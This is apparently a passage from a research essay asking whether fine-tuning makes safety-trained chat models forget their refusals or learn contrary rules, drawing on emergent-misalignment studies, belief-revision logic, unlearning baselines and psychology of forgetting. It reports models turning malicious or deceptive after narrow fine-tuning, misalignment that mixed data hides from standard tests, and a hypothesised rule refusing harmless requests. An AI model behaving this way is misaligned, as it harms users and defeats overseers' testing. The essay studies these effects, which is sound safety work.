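The contrast still doesn't show whether a lost refusal was forgotten or reversed. The models trained on insecure code mostly kept their refusals, so there is little loss to classify. The models trained to comply did lose theirs, and their harmless answers to the eight questions show that they didn't learn a rule of general malice. But a contrary rule about refusals is much narrower and would lead a model to refuse harmless requests, which the eight questions were not designed to detect. Betley and colleagues had the judge mark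 clear refusals separately instead of scoring them, and the misalignment rates don't include them.

### Did the malice come from the new data?

Researchers disagree about whether the malice was learned. It seems to have been learned in the version of GPT-4o that became misaligned without having had safety training. Betley and colleagues ran a similar test on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code but not after training on secure code. Something in the insecure code must have taught the model to answer this way, or at least strengthened existing tendencies.

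The fine-tuned base models answered every question with code, so the researchers had to place their questions inside a small web program. This made some answers hard to classify. For instance, a line of code that displays "join my cult" on a web page could count as insecure code or as a malicious answer.

Giordani, who thinks that the training wears alignment away, compared the gradients that a chat model receives from insecure code with those it receives when the user has asked for the same code for teaching. After Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients, those from the two datasets were often unrelated or pointed in opposite directions, even though the answers were identical. This shows that the request affects what a model learns from an answer. It is weak evidence that the training wears alignment away, because a gradient that opposes alignment could be removing the old behavior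 or installing its opposite.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also favor the erosion explanation, because models that were better aligned at the start lost more of their alignment (a correlation of −0.60). They acknowledge that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. A model that starts with a high score also has more points to lose.

### Who chooses the situations?

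One objection to the fourth view is that the result can depend heavily on which untrained situations are chosen. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the eight questions were selected after the fact because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 6% instead of 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models with their own set of 240 unfinished sentences and found a consistent effect in only two, both very large.

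The wording of a question can matter more than its subject. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, which made the prompts look more like the coding data, the rate was 25%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate was still 22.3%.

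They found the same pattern in a model trained on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues say that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. This resembles masking, but only testers who asked the standard questions missed the misalignment. Refusals can be just as uneven, as they were in the medical model that Chhabra and colleagues examined.

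A defender of the view can reply that the choice of situations isn't arbitrary, because a tester can choose those where the competing hypotheses predict different behavior. The erased and contrary models would respond differently to harmless requests, so a tester who wants to distinguish them has to include some. The results on mixed data suggest that the tester should also vary how closely the prompts resemble the fine-tuning examples.

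*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterward, so the unevenness across situations isn't just noise. But this doesn't establish how much weight a tester should give each situation, and the choice of weights alone can move a rate from 6% to 20%.

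### When a model fits no category

A second objection is that a model's behavior may match none of the three states. Domingues and colleagues tested for eight kinds of misaligned behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items. For each model and dataset they left out items from the same subject area as the fine-tuning data. They measured each change as a share of the room there was for the behavior to get worse:

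shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 75% is therefore a shift of 0.5. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% had shifts that differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The largest difference within a pair was typically 0.28, about four times the difference expected from the choice of test items alone.

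Gemma-4-31B's average shift across the datasets was 0.425 for deception and at most 0.066 for each of the other seven behaviors. Calling this model either broadly misaligned or unaffected would be misleading. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so another run might produce a different profile. That weakens any claim about a dataset's effects, but the objection requires only one model with a mixed profile, and they found many.

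The natural reply is that forgetting can be a matter of degree, which one might measure using the two-weight models. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of refusal, a tester can estimate it by counting refusals. The tester can then subtract the score on similar harmless requests from the score on harmful ones to find how much harmfulness still adds to the tendency to refuse.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference in score |
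|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 88% | 12% | 4 |
| Outweighed rule | 12% | 0.2% | 4 |
| In between | 12% | 1.8% | 2 |
| Erased rule | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| Contrary rule | 12% | 73% | −3 |

The model in the middle row, with weights of −4 and 2, fits none of the three states, but it is easy to understand. Harmfulness counts half as much as it did in the chat model, so half of the rule is gone, and a push toward compliance outweighs the remaining half.

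Some philosophers treat all dispositions this way. On an account by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone strikes it. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of those cases. The account also handles the packed glass, which is still disposed to break because it would break in many cases where the packing is absent. But the cases are hard to count, because there are infinitely many and some seem more relevant than others.

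A single number for refusals has a similar weakness because it averages over different kinds of request. Suppose the difference in score is 4 for requests about fraud and −3 for requests about weapons. The average is 0.5, which looks like a nearly erased rule, although the rule is at full strength for fraud and reversed for weapons. Domingues and colleagues found in real models that the eight-question score tracked the average shift well (a correlation of 0.84) but left about 40% of the variation in the profiles unexplained. It therefore makes more sense to ask what happened to a model's refusals of one kind of request than to its refusals in general. Even then, zero on this scale means "no rule" only if a model without the rule would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often.

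## What a loss is measured against

Measuring forgetting requires a zero point, called the neutral baseline, which is the behavior expected of a model without the rule. A fall in refusals counts as losing the rule until it reaches the baseline, and as learning something contrary after that. Even how much of a single gradient step counts as erasing and how much as writing depends on the baseline. Logicians who study changes of belief have an agreed neutral state, so their theory helps show what a chat model lacks.

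### Giving up a belief and adopting its opposite

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief change in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, B, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) distinguishes three attitudes to a sentence *a*. The person accepts *a* if it is in B, rejects it if its negation, ¬*a*, is in B, and has no opinion if B contains neither.

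Contraction, B ÷ *a*, removes *a* and adds nothing. Expansion, B + *a*, adds *a* and removes nothing. Revision, B * *a*, adds *a* and removes whatever would contradict it. Two identities connect these operations:

Levi identity: B * *a* = (B ÷ ¬*a*) + *a*

Harper identity: B ÷ *a* = B ∩ (B * ¬*a*)

The sign ∩ stands for the sentences that two sets share. Suppose a tourist believes that a museum is open on Mondays and that it has a café. By the Levi identity, she can come to believe that it is closed on Mondays by first giving up the belief that it is open and then adding the belief that it is closed. By the Harper identity, giving up the belief that it is open leaves her with only the beliefs she would hold both before and after that change of mind. She still believes that the museum has a café, but she has no belief about whether it is open on Mondays.

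The Levi identity looks like the delta rule's erase term followed by its write term, but the tourist can stop between the two steps, when she believes neither sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) also describes a version of the theory in which she can take the steps in reverse, passing through a state where she believes both. A memory could stop in either state only if it had separate erase and write gates.

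New information can make someone drop a belief without adopting its opposite. In an example from Lin's *Belief Revision Theory*, someone believes that Verdi is Italian and Bizet is French, and then learns that the two composers are compatriots. She drops both beliefs, since either could be the false one, and adopts the negation of neither. Some critics of the theory argue that contraction should add the new information that caused the loss, because we usually stop believing something when we learn something that contradicts it. Adding it here would still leave her with no opinion on whether Verdi is Italian.

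Someone who has given up a belief can also differ from someone who never had it, so "no longer believes" and "never believed" are two different candidates for a neutral state. The standard theory includes a disputed principle called recovery, under which someone who gives up a belief and then regains it also regains everything else she lost with it. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader believes, from a book, that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had any children. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. By recovery, she must again believe in both the son and the daughter. This means that even while she had no opinion about whether Cleopatra had children, she must have kept the belief that *if* Cleopatra had a child, she had a son. Someone who had never opened the book would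 have no reason to believe that.

The theory suits rules as well as beliefs, since it grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes. Suppose a law makes shops close on Sundays. Parliament can repeal it, which leaves shops free to choose, or replace it with a law that makes them open. The two changes are easy to tell apart by reading the law but harder to tell apart by watching the shops, because on any given Sunday a shop is either open or closed, whatever the law.

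Like the shop, a chat model has to produce some reply and has no statute book to consult. Gärdenfors calls a set of beliefs maximal if it contains either *a* or ¬*a* for every sentence *a*. If a set has to stay maximal, removing *a* means adding ¬*a*, so giving up a belief is the same as adopting its opposite. Gärdenfors treats such sets as a defect. He calls it discomforting that one early recipe for contraction, combined with the Levi identity, left people with an opinion on everything as soon as they learned something that contradicted an old belief.

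The comparison isn't exact, because a model assigns probabilities to its replies and could give two of them equal probability. But it isn't clear that a model with no rule would do that.

### Three candidates for "no rule"

Suppose a hypothetical chat model refuses 20% of harmful requests before safety training, 95% after it, and 5% after later fine-tuning. Suppose also that a model that had never read anything about harmful activities would refuse 2%.

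| State that counts as having no rule | Refusal rate in that state | Loss of the rule | Gain of contrary behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before safety training | 20% | 75 points | 15 points |
| Equal chances of refusing and complying | 50% | 45 points | 45 points |
| A model never trained on the topic | 2% | 90 points | None |

Every row describes the same fine-tuned model. According to the first row, the model has mostly forgotten its rule; according to the second, it has forgotten and learned equally; and according to the third, it has only forgotten, with 3 points of the rule left. The result also depends on the scale. With the model before safety training as the baseline, contrary behavior makes up 17% of the change measured in percentage points but 26% of the change measured in log odds.

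For tracing a model's history, the natural baseline is the model before safety training, because the model was once in that state. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon et al., 2026) uses a baseline of this kind for knowledge. It counts a test question as forgotten if a model answered it correctly before a later stage of training and incorrectly afterward. This kind of baseline is harder to use for refusals because a base model may not be answering at all. It might continue a harmful question with three more questions, which is neither refusing nor complying, so its refusal rate depends on how the tester classifies such replies.

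An advantage of using equal chances as the baseline is that it requires no other model. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses equal chances as one target for unlearning, the deliberate removal of something a model has learned. With C possible answers, the distance from equal chances is log C − H, where H is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out they are. With two answers, refusing and complying, this distance is 0.49 whether a model refuses 95% or 5% of the time. If fine-tuning moves a model from the first rate to the second, its new rule is exactly as strong as the old one by this measure, but it favors complying.

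Assuming equal chances makes most sense when a model that lacks the answer guesses at random. Harmon and colleagues assume this happens on multiple-choice questions, and they correct for the changes that luck alone would cause. In their example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% on four-option questions counts as about 6 points of forgetting instead of 10. But there is no similar reason to expect a model without a rule about harm to choose at random whether to help.

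The neutral rate of refusal also depends on which possibilities get equal chances. *Unilogit* (2025) describes an unlearning method that gives the unwanted word a probability of 1 divided by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, that is 0.001%. If every refusal began with "Sorry", a model that refused 5% of harmful requests would refuse 5,000 times as often as a neutral one. If refusal and compliance got equal chances instead, the neutral rate would be 50%, and the same model would look strongly biased toward compliance.

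Most unlearning researchers prefer the third kind of baseline, a model that never saw the relevant data. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines exact unlearning as retraining from scratch without the "forget set", the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, uses the same ideal. This baseline gives "no rule" a factual meaning, and a developer could in principle train the model and count its refusals.

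The result would be a range, because training is partly random. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore uses the whole distribution of retrained models as its reference. If retrained models refused between 2% and 8% of harmful requests, a fine-tuned model that refused 5% would not be clearly above or below the baseline.

A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't specify what belongs in the forget set, though it is exact once that set is chosen. If the set contains only the examples from safety training, the retrained model is close to the model before safety training, and the first and third rows of the table become nearly the same. If it also contains every text about fraud, poison and weapons, the retrained model might comply because it doesn't recognize a harmful request, or give useless answers because it knows nothing about the subject. Putting every refusal of any kind in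 the forget set would produce yet another model.

Retraining a large model also takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for substitutes. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the original model's answers to inputs it was never trained on as examples of how a model responds without the relevant knowledge. This makes sense for separate facts, since learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict a stranger's. It would fail for refusals, because a chat model that has learned to refuse also refuses harmful requests it has never seen. The baseline refusal rate would then be near 95%, and a model that still refused as before would be scored as if it had never learned to refuse.

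Another shortcut in the survey is to train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This reply is a trained behavior, though it looks like the missing third state. It is also a way of declining to answer, so if the rule to be forgotten is about refusing, the reply meant to represent the absence of a rule would be the old rule's output.

### Swapping the roles

Safety training also suppressed the model's compliance with harmful requests. In the invented figures, the model complied with 80% of these requests before safety training, 5% after it, and 95% after fine-tuning. If compliance is the behavior of interest, safety training caused a loss of 75 percentage points, and fine-tuning restored all of it and added another 15. The same two changes can therefore be described as learning to refuse and then forgetting, or as forgetting how to comply and then remembering.

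Both descriptions are fair. Harmon and colleagues study whether later training makes a model forget knowledge from pretraining. Giordani, who explains emergent misalignment as erosion, also treats the earlier behavior as having been there all along.

Refusing and complying are both learned behaviors when measured from the model's initial random weights, which produced gibberish. The base model learned from its training text how people respond to requests. Nobody deliberately taught it to comply with harmful ones, whereas developers did deliberately teach the model to refuse. That difference is a reason to care more about losing the refusals, but it doesn't show that losing them is the only loss.

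### Measuring a learner against itself

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, propose a definition of forgetting that needs no neutral baseline. To separate forgetting from poor performance and from justified updates, they compare a learner only with its own predictions. They reason that data a learner has generated itself give it no new information, so if training on such data changes its predictions on average, the learner must have lost information it had before.

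Write q for the probabilities that the learner assigns to sequences of future outcomes. To test the learner, make a copy, draw an outcome from the copy's own predictions, and train the copy on that outcome as if it were real. Repeat this for k steps. Then do the same with many other copies and average their predictions, which gives q*ₖ. The learner is self-consistent over k steps if

q = q*ₖ

and its propensity to forget is the distance between the two:

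Γₖ = D(q ‖ q*ₖ)

D can be any suitable measure of how far apart two distributions are. When the learner doesn't predict its own inputs, such as the questions users ask a chat model, those inputs come from held-out data.

Sanati and colleagues prove that Γₖ is zero for every k if the learner follows Bayes' rule exactly. Such a learner gives each hypothesis θ a probability P(θ), and after an outcome x it changes this to P(x | θ)P(θ) / P(x). Averaging the new probability over all outcomes, weighted by the probability P(x) the learner gives each one, cancels the P(x) in the denominator and leaves the sum of P(x | θ)P(θ) over all x. Since the probabilities P(x | θ) add up to one, this sum is P(θ), the original probability. A single outcome can still change the probability the learner gives a hypothesis, but the average change it expects is zero. The proof holds even if none of the hypotheses is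 true.

### Two learners that expect 80% refusals

An example shows how a learner can fail the test. Two learners watch a series of replies, each a refusal or a compliance, and predict the next. One stores a single number, its estimate of the refusal rate, and moves it halfway toward 1 after each refusal and halfway toward 0 after each compliance. Its estimate is now 0.8. The other is an exact Bayesian learner whose current belief about the refusal rate is a Beta(8, 2) distribution. It predicts as if it had counted eight refusals and two compliances, so it also puts the chance that the next reply is a refusal at 0.8.

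| Prediction | Before | After a refusal (chance 0.8) | After a compliance (chance 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-number learner, one refusal | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Single-number learner, two refusals running | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Bayesian learner, one refusal | 0.8 | 0.818 | 0.727 | 0.8 |
| Bayesian learner, two refusals running | 0.655 | 0.682 | 0.545 | 0.655 |

Training on one self-generated outcome leaves both learners' average prediction for the next reply at 0.8. But the single-number learner's chance of two refusals in a row rises from 0.64 to 0.68, although it has seen nothing new, while the Bayesian learner's stays at 0.655. A test of single replies would have missed this difference. Over pairs of replies, the single-number learner's propensity to forget is about 0.026 when D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice.

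More training on its own output makes the first learner worse. Its average chance of two refusals is 0.71 after two steps and approaches 0.8 with more steps. By then nearly every copy either always predicts refusal (about 80% of copies) or never does (about 20%). Sanati and colleagues give the same explanation for why generative models deteriorate when trained on their own output.

The Bayesian figure of 0.655 depends on the proof's assumption that both replies come from one unknown refusal rate, so a first refusal makes a second more likely (8/10 × 9/11). The paper's general definition instead holds the learner's predictions fixed across future replies. Taken literally, that makes the two replies independent, and the Bayesian learner's chance of two refusals moves from 0.640 to 0.641. This drift is tiny compared with the other learner's, but it isn't zero, so the theorem needs the mixture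 of hypotheses assumed in the proof as well as the general definition.

### Justified change and lost evidence

The account works best when a behavior disappears for a good reason. After 100 compliances in a row, the Bayesian learner's estimate of the refusal rate falls from 80% to 8/110, or about 7%. By Sanati and colleagues' definition, the learner has forgotten nothing, because the eight refusals still count as much as before and the new evidence outnumbers them. The single-number learner's estimate falls below 0.1% after only ten compliances, and by then its state retains almost nothing from the earlier data.

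The same difference appears when the order of the evidence changes. After one more refusal and one more compliance, the Bayesian learner's estimate is 75% whichever came first. The other learner's estimate is 45% if the refusal came first and 70% if the compliance did. A chat model gets its safety training before its fine-tuning, so a learning rule that gives extra weight to the latest examples will favor the fine-tuning.

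Neural networks trained by gradient descent resembled the single-number learner. Sanati and colleagues measured forgetting in small networks by training copies of each on their own predictions, with a standard setup of 1,000 copies and 40 steps. The propensity to forget was above zero in every kind of task they tried, even when the kind of data stayed the same, and it jumped when a new task began. Forgetting wasn't simply a defect, since a learner that never updates has a perfect score of zero, and networks often learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting. In a test on photographs, the more accurate types of network also forgot more.

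They didn't test language models, for which thousands of extra training runs would be very expensive. Fraser and colleagues came closest to such a test on refusals when they fine-tuned a model on its own answers, which barely weakened its refusals. This suggests that the model's propensity to forget explains little of the loss by itself. But they measured only how often the model complied with harmful requests, and that rate could stay level while other predictions drifted, as the single-number learner's estimate did.

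### What the measure can't classify

Γₖ scores a learner in a given state by averaging over outcomes the learner predicts, so it doesn't depend on the answer in the next real training example. The single-number learner's score is 0.026 whether that example is a refusal, which raises its estimate, or a compliance, which halves it. The measure can therefore show that a training method tends to discard information, but not whether a particular model lost its refusals that way.

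Some of the verdicts are also far from the ordinary meaning of "forget". Sanati and colleagues consider a classifier that reverses all its answers at every step, and conclude that it forgets nothing because the reversals match its predictions of its own behavior. A model that switched from refusing to complying on a fixed schedule would presumably get the same verdict, so a different test would be needed to tell whether it still had its rule.

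One could still use the Bayesian learner as a standard for single cases, by asking how far its refusal rate would have fallen after the same fine-tuning. Any further drop in the actual model would be forgetting. For harmless fine-tuning, the answer depends on which hypotheses the ideal learner starts with. Suppose it gives a 95% chance to "refuse harmful requests and comply with all others" and 5% to "comply with everything". Both hypotheses predict compliance with harmless requests, so harmless examples don't favor either, and the expected refusal rate on harmful requests stays at 95%. Any drop in the actual model's refusal rate would then count as forgetting.

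Suppose the 95% hypothesis describes a generally cautious assistant, which refuses every harmful request but also turns down 10% of harmless ones. Each harmless request answered helpfully is then slight evidence against caution. After 50 such answers, the odds on caution fall from 19 to 1 to about 1 to 10 (19 × 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.098), and the expected refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 95% to 9%. An exact Bayesian learner would therefore lose nearly all its refusals after training on harmless data, without having forgotten anything. If a chat model did the same, whether it had forgotten its rule would depend on which set of hypotheses is the right standard for it. Choosing that standard is much like choosing a neutral baseline.

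## Whether learning erases or adds: the older dispute in psychology

The four views disagree about which baseline to treat as neutral and about whether a learner has units of memory, meaning separate items that training can change one at a time. If a chat model stored "refuse harmful requests" as one unit, researchers could check whether fine-tuning had weakened that unit or left it alone and added another. If its memory has no such units, the question of whether fine-tuning erased or added something may have no answer. Psychologists argued about the same question for much of the twentieth century, first in people learning lists of words and then in animals learning to fear a sound.

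### Fading or interference

In 1914 Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of disuse", under which a connection between a situation and a response weakens if it goes unused for some time. This is the decay theory of forgetting, which treats the loss as strictly passive. As MacLeod explains in *Interference theory*, a history of the subject, John McGeoch attacked the theory in 1932, arguing that time by itself explains nothing. He thought forgetting happens mainly because new activity during that time interferes with the old memory.

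The ideal test of decay would keep the brain alive but stop it from learning anything new. *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting* (Wixted, 2004) describes a 1924 experiment that came close by using sleep. Two students lived in a laboratory and memorized nonsense syllables, then either slept or stayed awake. They forgot much less while asleep, although decay should have been the same in both cases. Most psychologists then gave up on decay, but it is hard to rule out completely because nobody can keep a waking person's mind empty.

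Interference can work in two ways. Suppose someone learns to answer the syllable "vop" with "gentle" and later learns to answer it with "rusty". Psychologists write the first pair as A–B and the second as A–C. McGeoch believed that A–B keeps its full strength while the person learns A–C, and that C competes with B when the person tries to remember. In the terms used for refusals, B is outweighed. Arthur Melton and his colleague Irwin argued in 1940 that learning A–C also weakens A–B itself. They called this unlearning, and it would be at least partial erasure.

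Their evidence came from people's mistakes. With more practice on a second list, people forgot more of the first, but beyond a certain point they gave fewer second-list answers by mistake. If competition caused all the forgetting, those mistakes should have kept increasing too. A rival explanation was that people who know both lists well notice the wrong word and keep quiet. Benton Underwood tested this by allowing eight seconds for each answer instead of the usual two, so that people could reject the wrong word and still find the right one, but they did no better.

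### A test that accepts both answers

A test that asks for one answer can't show whether people have forgotten the old answer (B) or still remember it but give the new one (C). In 1959 Barnes and Underwood asked for both. *Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes the procedure. People learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they got them all right once. They then practiced new adjectives for the same syllables for 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials. Finally, they had four minutes to write down both adjectives for every syllable.

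The more people practiced the second list, the fewer words they could write down from the first, and after the longest practice they remembered about half. Since B and C no longer had to compete, competition alone should have caused little or no loss. Many psychologists took this as proof of unlearning. Barnes and Underwood drew a milder conclusion, that the tendency to answer with B had weakened but B itself was not forgotten.

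Two later results support the milder reading. According to MacLeod, a 1971 study found that whether people remembered C for a syllable was independent of whether they remembered B. If storing C had overwritten B, people should have lost B mostly where they had learned C well. Mensink and Raaijmakers later built a model in which gradual changes in context make each memory easier or harder to retrieve, and it predicts both this independence and the interference.

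For the other finding, Delprato asked people to recall the first list 12 times before the both-answers test, without telling them whether they were right. On that test, they wrote down more first-list words than people who had spent the same time on an unrelated task. People who had learned only one list gained nothing from the extra attempts. Nobody had retaught the missing words, so at least some of the words that would have seemed unlearned on a single test were still in memory.

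The dispute was never clearly settled. If unlearned words are only suppressed, they might return after a rest. They did in five experiments that Delprato reviewed, after intervals of 16 minutes to 48 hours, but another five showed no clear sign of recovery. In 1973, Underwood and Leo Postman still saw no reason to abandon the idea of unlearning, whereas Wixted cites a 1966 study as showing that people don't unlearn old associations when they learn new ones.

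### The same lists in a neural network

McCloskey and Cohen gave the two-list task to a small neural network in 1989. Its input was the A item and a signal indicating which list to answer from, so it had all the information it needed to keep the lists apart. When they trained it on both lists mixed together, it learned both. When they trained it on one list and then the other, it forgot almost all of the first list after an amount of training on the second that left people remembering about half. *The Importance of Modeling for the Future of Molecular Studies of Learning* (O'Reilly and McClelland, 2000) shows the two results side by side, with memory of the first list declining gradually in people and abruptly in the network.

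When the signal called for B, the network's wrong answers tended to resemble C. A tester who looked at these answers, rather than only scoring the first list, would have said that the network had learned to give the new answer in the wrong place, not that it had forgotten the list.

The small memory used earlier to illustrate the delta rule behaves in the same way. Suppose it stores B under one key and then learns C under another, with both keys of length 1 and a dot product of α. After one full-strength step on the second key, looking up the first returns

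(1 − α²)B + αC

If the keys have nothing in common, α is 0 and the memory still returns B. If α is 0.5, it returns 0.75B + 0.5C, and B is still stronger. If α is 0.9, it returns 0.19B + 0.9C, which is much closer to C. The two answers are equally strong when α is about 0.62. The learning rule is the same throughout, and only the overlap between the keys determines whether the memory keeps its old answer. O'Reilly and McClelland likewise attribute the network's collapse to overlap, along with fast learning, which changes shared weights more.

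McCloskey and Cohen found a similar collapse in arithmetic. They trained a network on sums that involve 1, such as 1 + 3, and then on sums that involve 2. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the second set and to 30% after two. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, reproduced the collapse but blamed the strict separation of the two sets, since children keep seeing easy sums after they start on harder ones. They also found that the network had not entirely unlearned the old sums. Their objection matters less for chat models, because a developer who fine-tunes one on customer-service conversations often leaves out the earlier examples.

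### Extinction and the return of fear

Experiments on conditioned fear are closer to the case of refusals, because the animal learns to stop doing something. A rat hears a tone and then gets a mild shock. After several repetitions, it freezes when it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction.

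The best-known account of such learning is the Rescorla–Wagner model. It gives the association between tone and shock a single weight, w, and changes it after each tone by the delta rule:

w_new = w + η(r − w)

Here r is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the learning rate. During extinction r is always 0, so w shrinks toward zero. An animal that learned this way would end up with the weight it had before it first heard the tone. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, call this the model's main weakness, because most researchers now reject the idea that extinction is simply unlearning.

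They reject it because the fear can come back without any new pairing of tone and shock. In spontaneous recovery, the fear returns after time passes. In renewal, it returns when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear, after extinction somewhere else. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives a shock without the tone. *Context, time, and memory retrieval in the interference paradigms of Pavlovian learning* (1993), a review of such experiments, concludes that animals keep the memories of both phases and that their behavior may depend on which one they retrieve.

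### The same rule with more than one weight

Gershman and colleagues kept the delta rule but gave the animal more than one weight for it to change. In their model, the animal assumes that what it experiences has hidden causes, such as a state of affairs in which tones bring shocks and another in which they don't. Each cause has its own weight between tone and shock. After every trial, the animal uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability q that a given cause was at work, and then changes that cause's weight by

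w_new = w + ηq(r − w)

If the animal infers only one cause, q is 1 and this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If it infers a new cause, most of the learning goes into a new weight and the old weight hardly changes.

Suppose training has brought the weight to 1 and η is 0.5. The animal then hears the tone three times without a shock, and after each trial it assigns a 10% probability to the old cause and 90% to a new one.

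| | Rescorla–Wagner: the only weight | Hidden causes: old cause's weight | Hidden causes: new cause's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After one tone alone | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 |
| After two | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 |
| After three | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0 |

To predict the next shock, the second animal averages its two weights according to how likely each cause is to be active then. In the model, a cause's probability of being active again is inversely proportional to the time since it was last active. Suppose the test comes ten days after fear training and one day after extinction. If we count the two sessions equally and ignore any third cause, the odds of the old cause against the new one are 1/10 to 1, a probability of about 9%. The second animal therefore expects a shock of 0.09 × 0.86, or 0.08. The first animal, which follows the Rescorla–Wagner model, expects 0.13, so both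 look nearly fearless.

Ninety days later, both sessions are far in the past, so the odds are 1/100 to 1/91 and the old cause has a probability of 48%. The expected shock rises to 0.41, while the Rescorla–Wagner animal still expects 0.13. In this model, spontaneous recovery happens because the animal becomes less sure during the wait that the safe period is still going on, not because the old weight grows back.

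The model also explains the 10%. A missing shock is more surprising if the animal strongly expected one, and surprise is evidence for a new cause. In a simplified version, a tone without a shock multiplies the odds on the old cause by exp(−w²/2σ²), where σ² is the amount of random variation the animal expects in the shocks. The next table uses starting odds of 4 to 1 and a σ² of 0.14.

| Old weight before the trial | Fall under Rescorla–Wagner | Chance that the old cause was at work | Fall in the old cause's weight |
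|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 78% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.05 |

Under Rescorla–Wagner, a bigger surprise always erases more of the old memory, but in models where the animal infers hidden causes, a moderate surprise erases the most. A small surprise leaves little to correct, while a large one makes the animal infer that it is in a new situation, so it stores a new memory and keeps the old one.

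The same learning rule can therefore erase or add, depending on the units it works on. This is also true of the two-weight model of refusals, but its scores gave no reason to prefer one description of its units. The hidden-cause model gives a reason to count two memories instead of one, since an animal with two can become afraid again after a rest. Erasing and adding are still matters of degree in this model, because the three lessons in the first table mostly went to the new cause but also removed 14% of the old weight.

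Experiments with drugs support the idea of two memories. Gershman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave medaka fish a drug that blocks protein production. Fish that got the drug after a single tone without a shock lost their fear, but fish that got it after many such tones lost the effect of extinction instead, and their fear was high again the next day. The drug could hardly have brought the fear back if extinction had already erased it. Researchers disagree about what these drugs do in the brain, but any account still has to explain why the same drug had opposite effects.

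In both rats and people, playing the tone once between ten minutes and an hour before extinction leaves less fear at a later test than extinction alone. This is also hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner model, because the first tone is itself an extinction trial and the model gives no reason why a pause after it should matter. In the hidden-cause model, the animal keeps revising its estimates and weights during the pause, while the old cause still seems to be at work, and this makes the old memory open to change in the extinction session that follows.

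Gershman and colleagues chose the model's settings by hand and aimed to match the direction of experimental results, not their exact size. They don't claim that the brain carries out the model's equations. The model implies that spontaneous recovery is never complete, but a few experiments have found recovery that looked complete.

### When extinction does erase

Some extinction seems to destroy the original memory. *The Role of the Entorhinal Cortex in Extinction* (Bevilaqua, Rossato and colleagues, 2008) describes work by two research groups on rats that had learned a mild fear. When extinction began within about an hour of training, the fear didn't return spontaneously. When it began one or three days after training, the fear came back quickly. The hidden-cause model predicts this difference because events close together in time are more likely to share a cause, in which case the tones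 without shocks would change the old weight.

Chemical evidence from another task supports the same conclusion. Rats learned to avoid a place where they had received a shock, and after unusually long exposure to that place without shocks, the avoidance didn't readily return. To relearn it, the rats needed new gene activity and protein production in the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories, just as they would to learn something new. After ordinary extinction, by contrast, relearning is usually much faster than the first learning.

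Bevilaqua and colleagues still don't claim that these memories were gone. A hidden or strongly inhibited fragment could remain in the brain and reappear much later. No behavioral test can rule that out, since a failure to recover the memory shows only that the conditions tried so far didn't bring it back. The same is true of a chat model that no prompt has made refuse, though researchers can at least inspect its weights.

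### How far the comparison carries over to chat models

People may forget gradually because their brains have two learning systems. O'Reilly and McClelland argue that the hippocampus learns quickly and stores each event in a largely separate pattern of activity, while the neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns to pick up what many events have in common. One system can't do both jobs well, because the overlap that allows generalization also causes interference. Fine-tuning trains a single network with heavily shared weights, so partial forgetting in people is weak evidence that a chat model's old rules survive.

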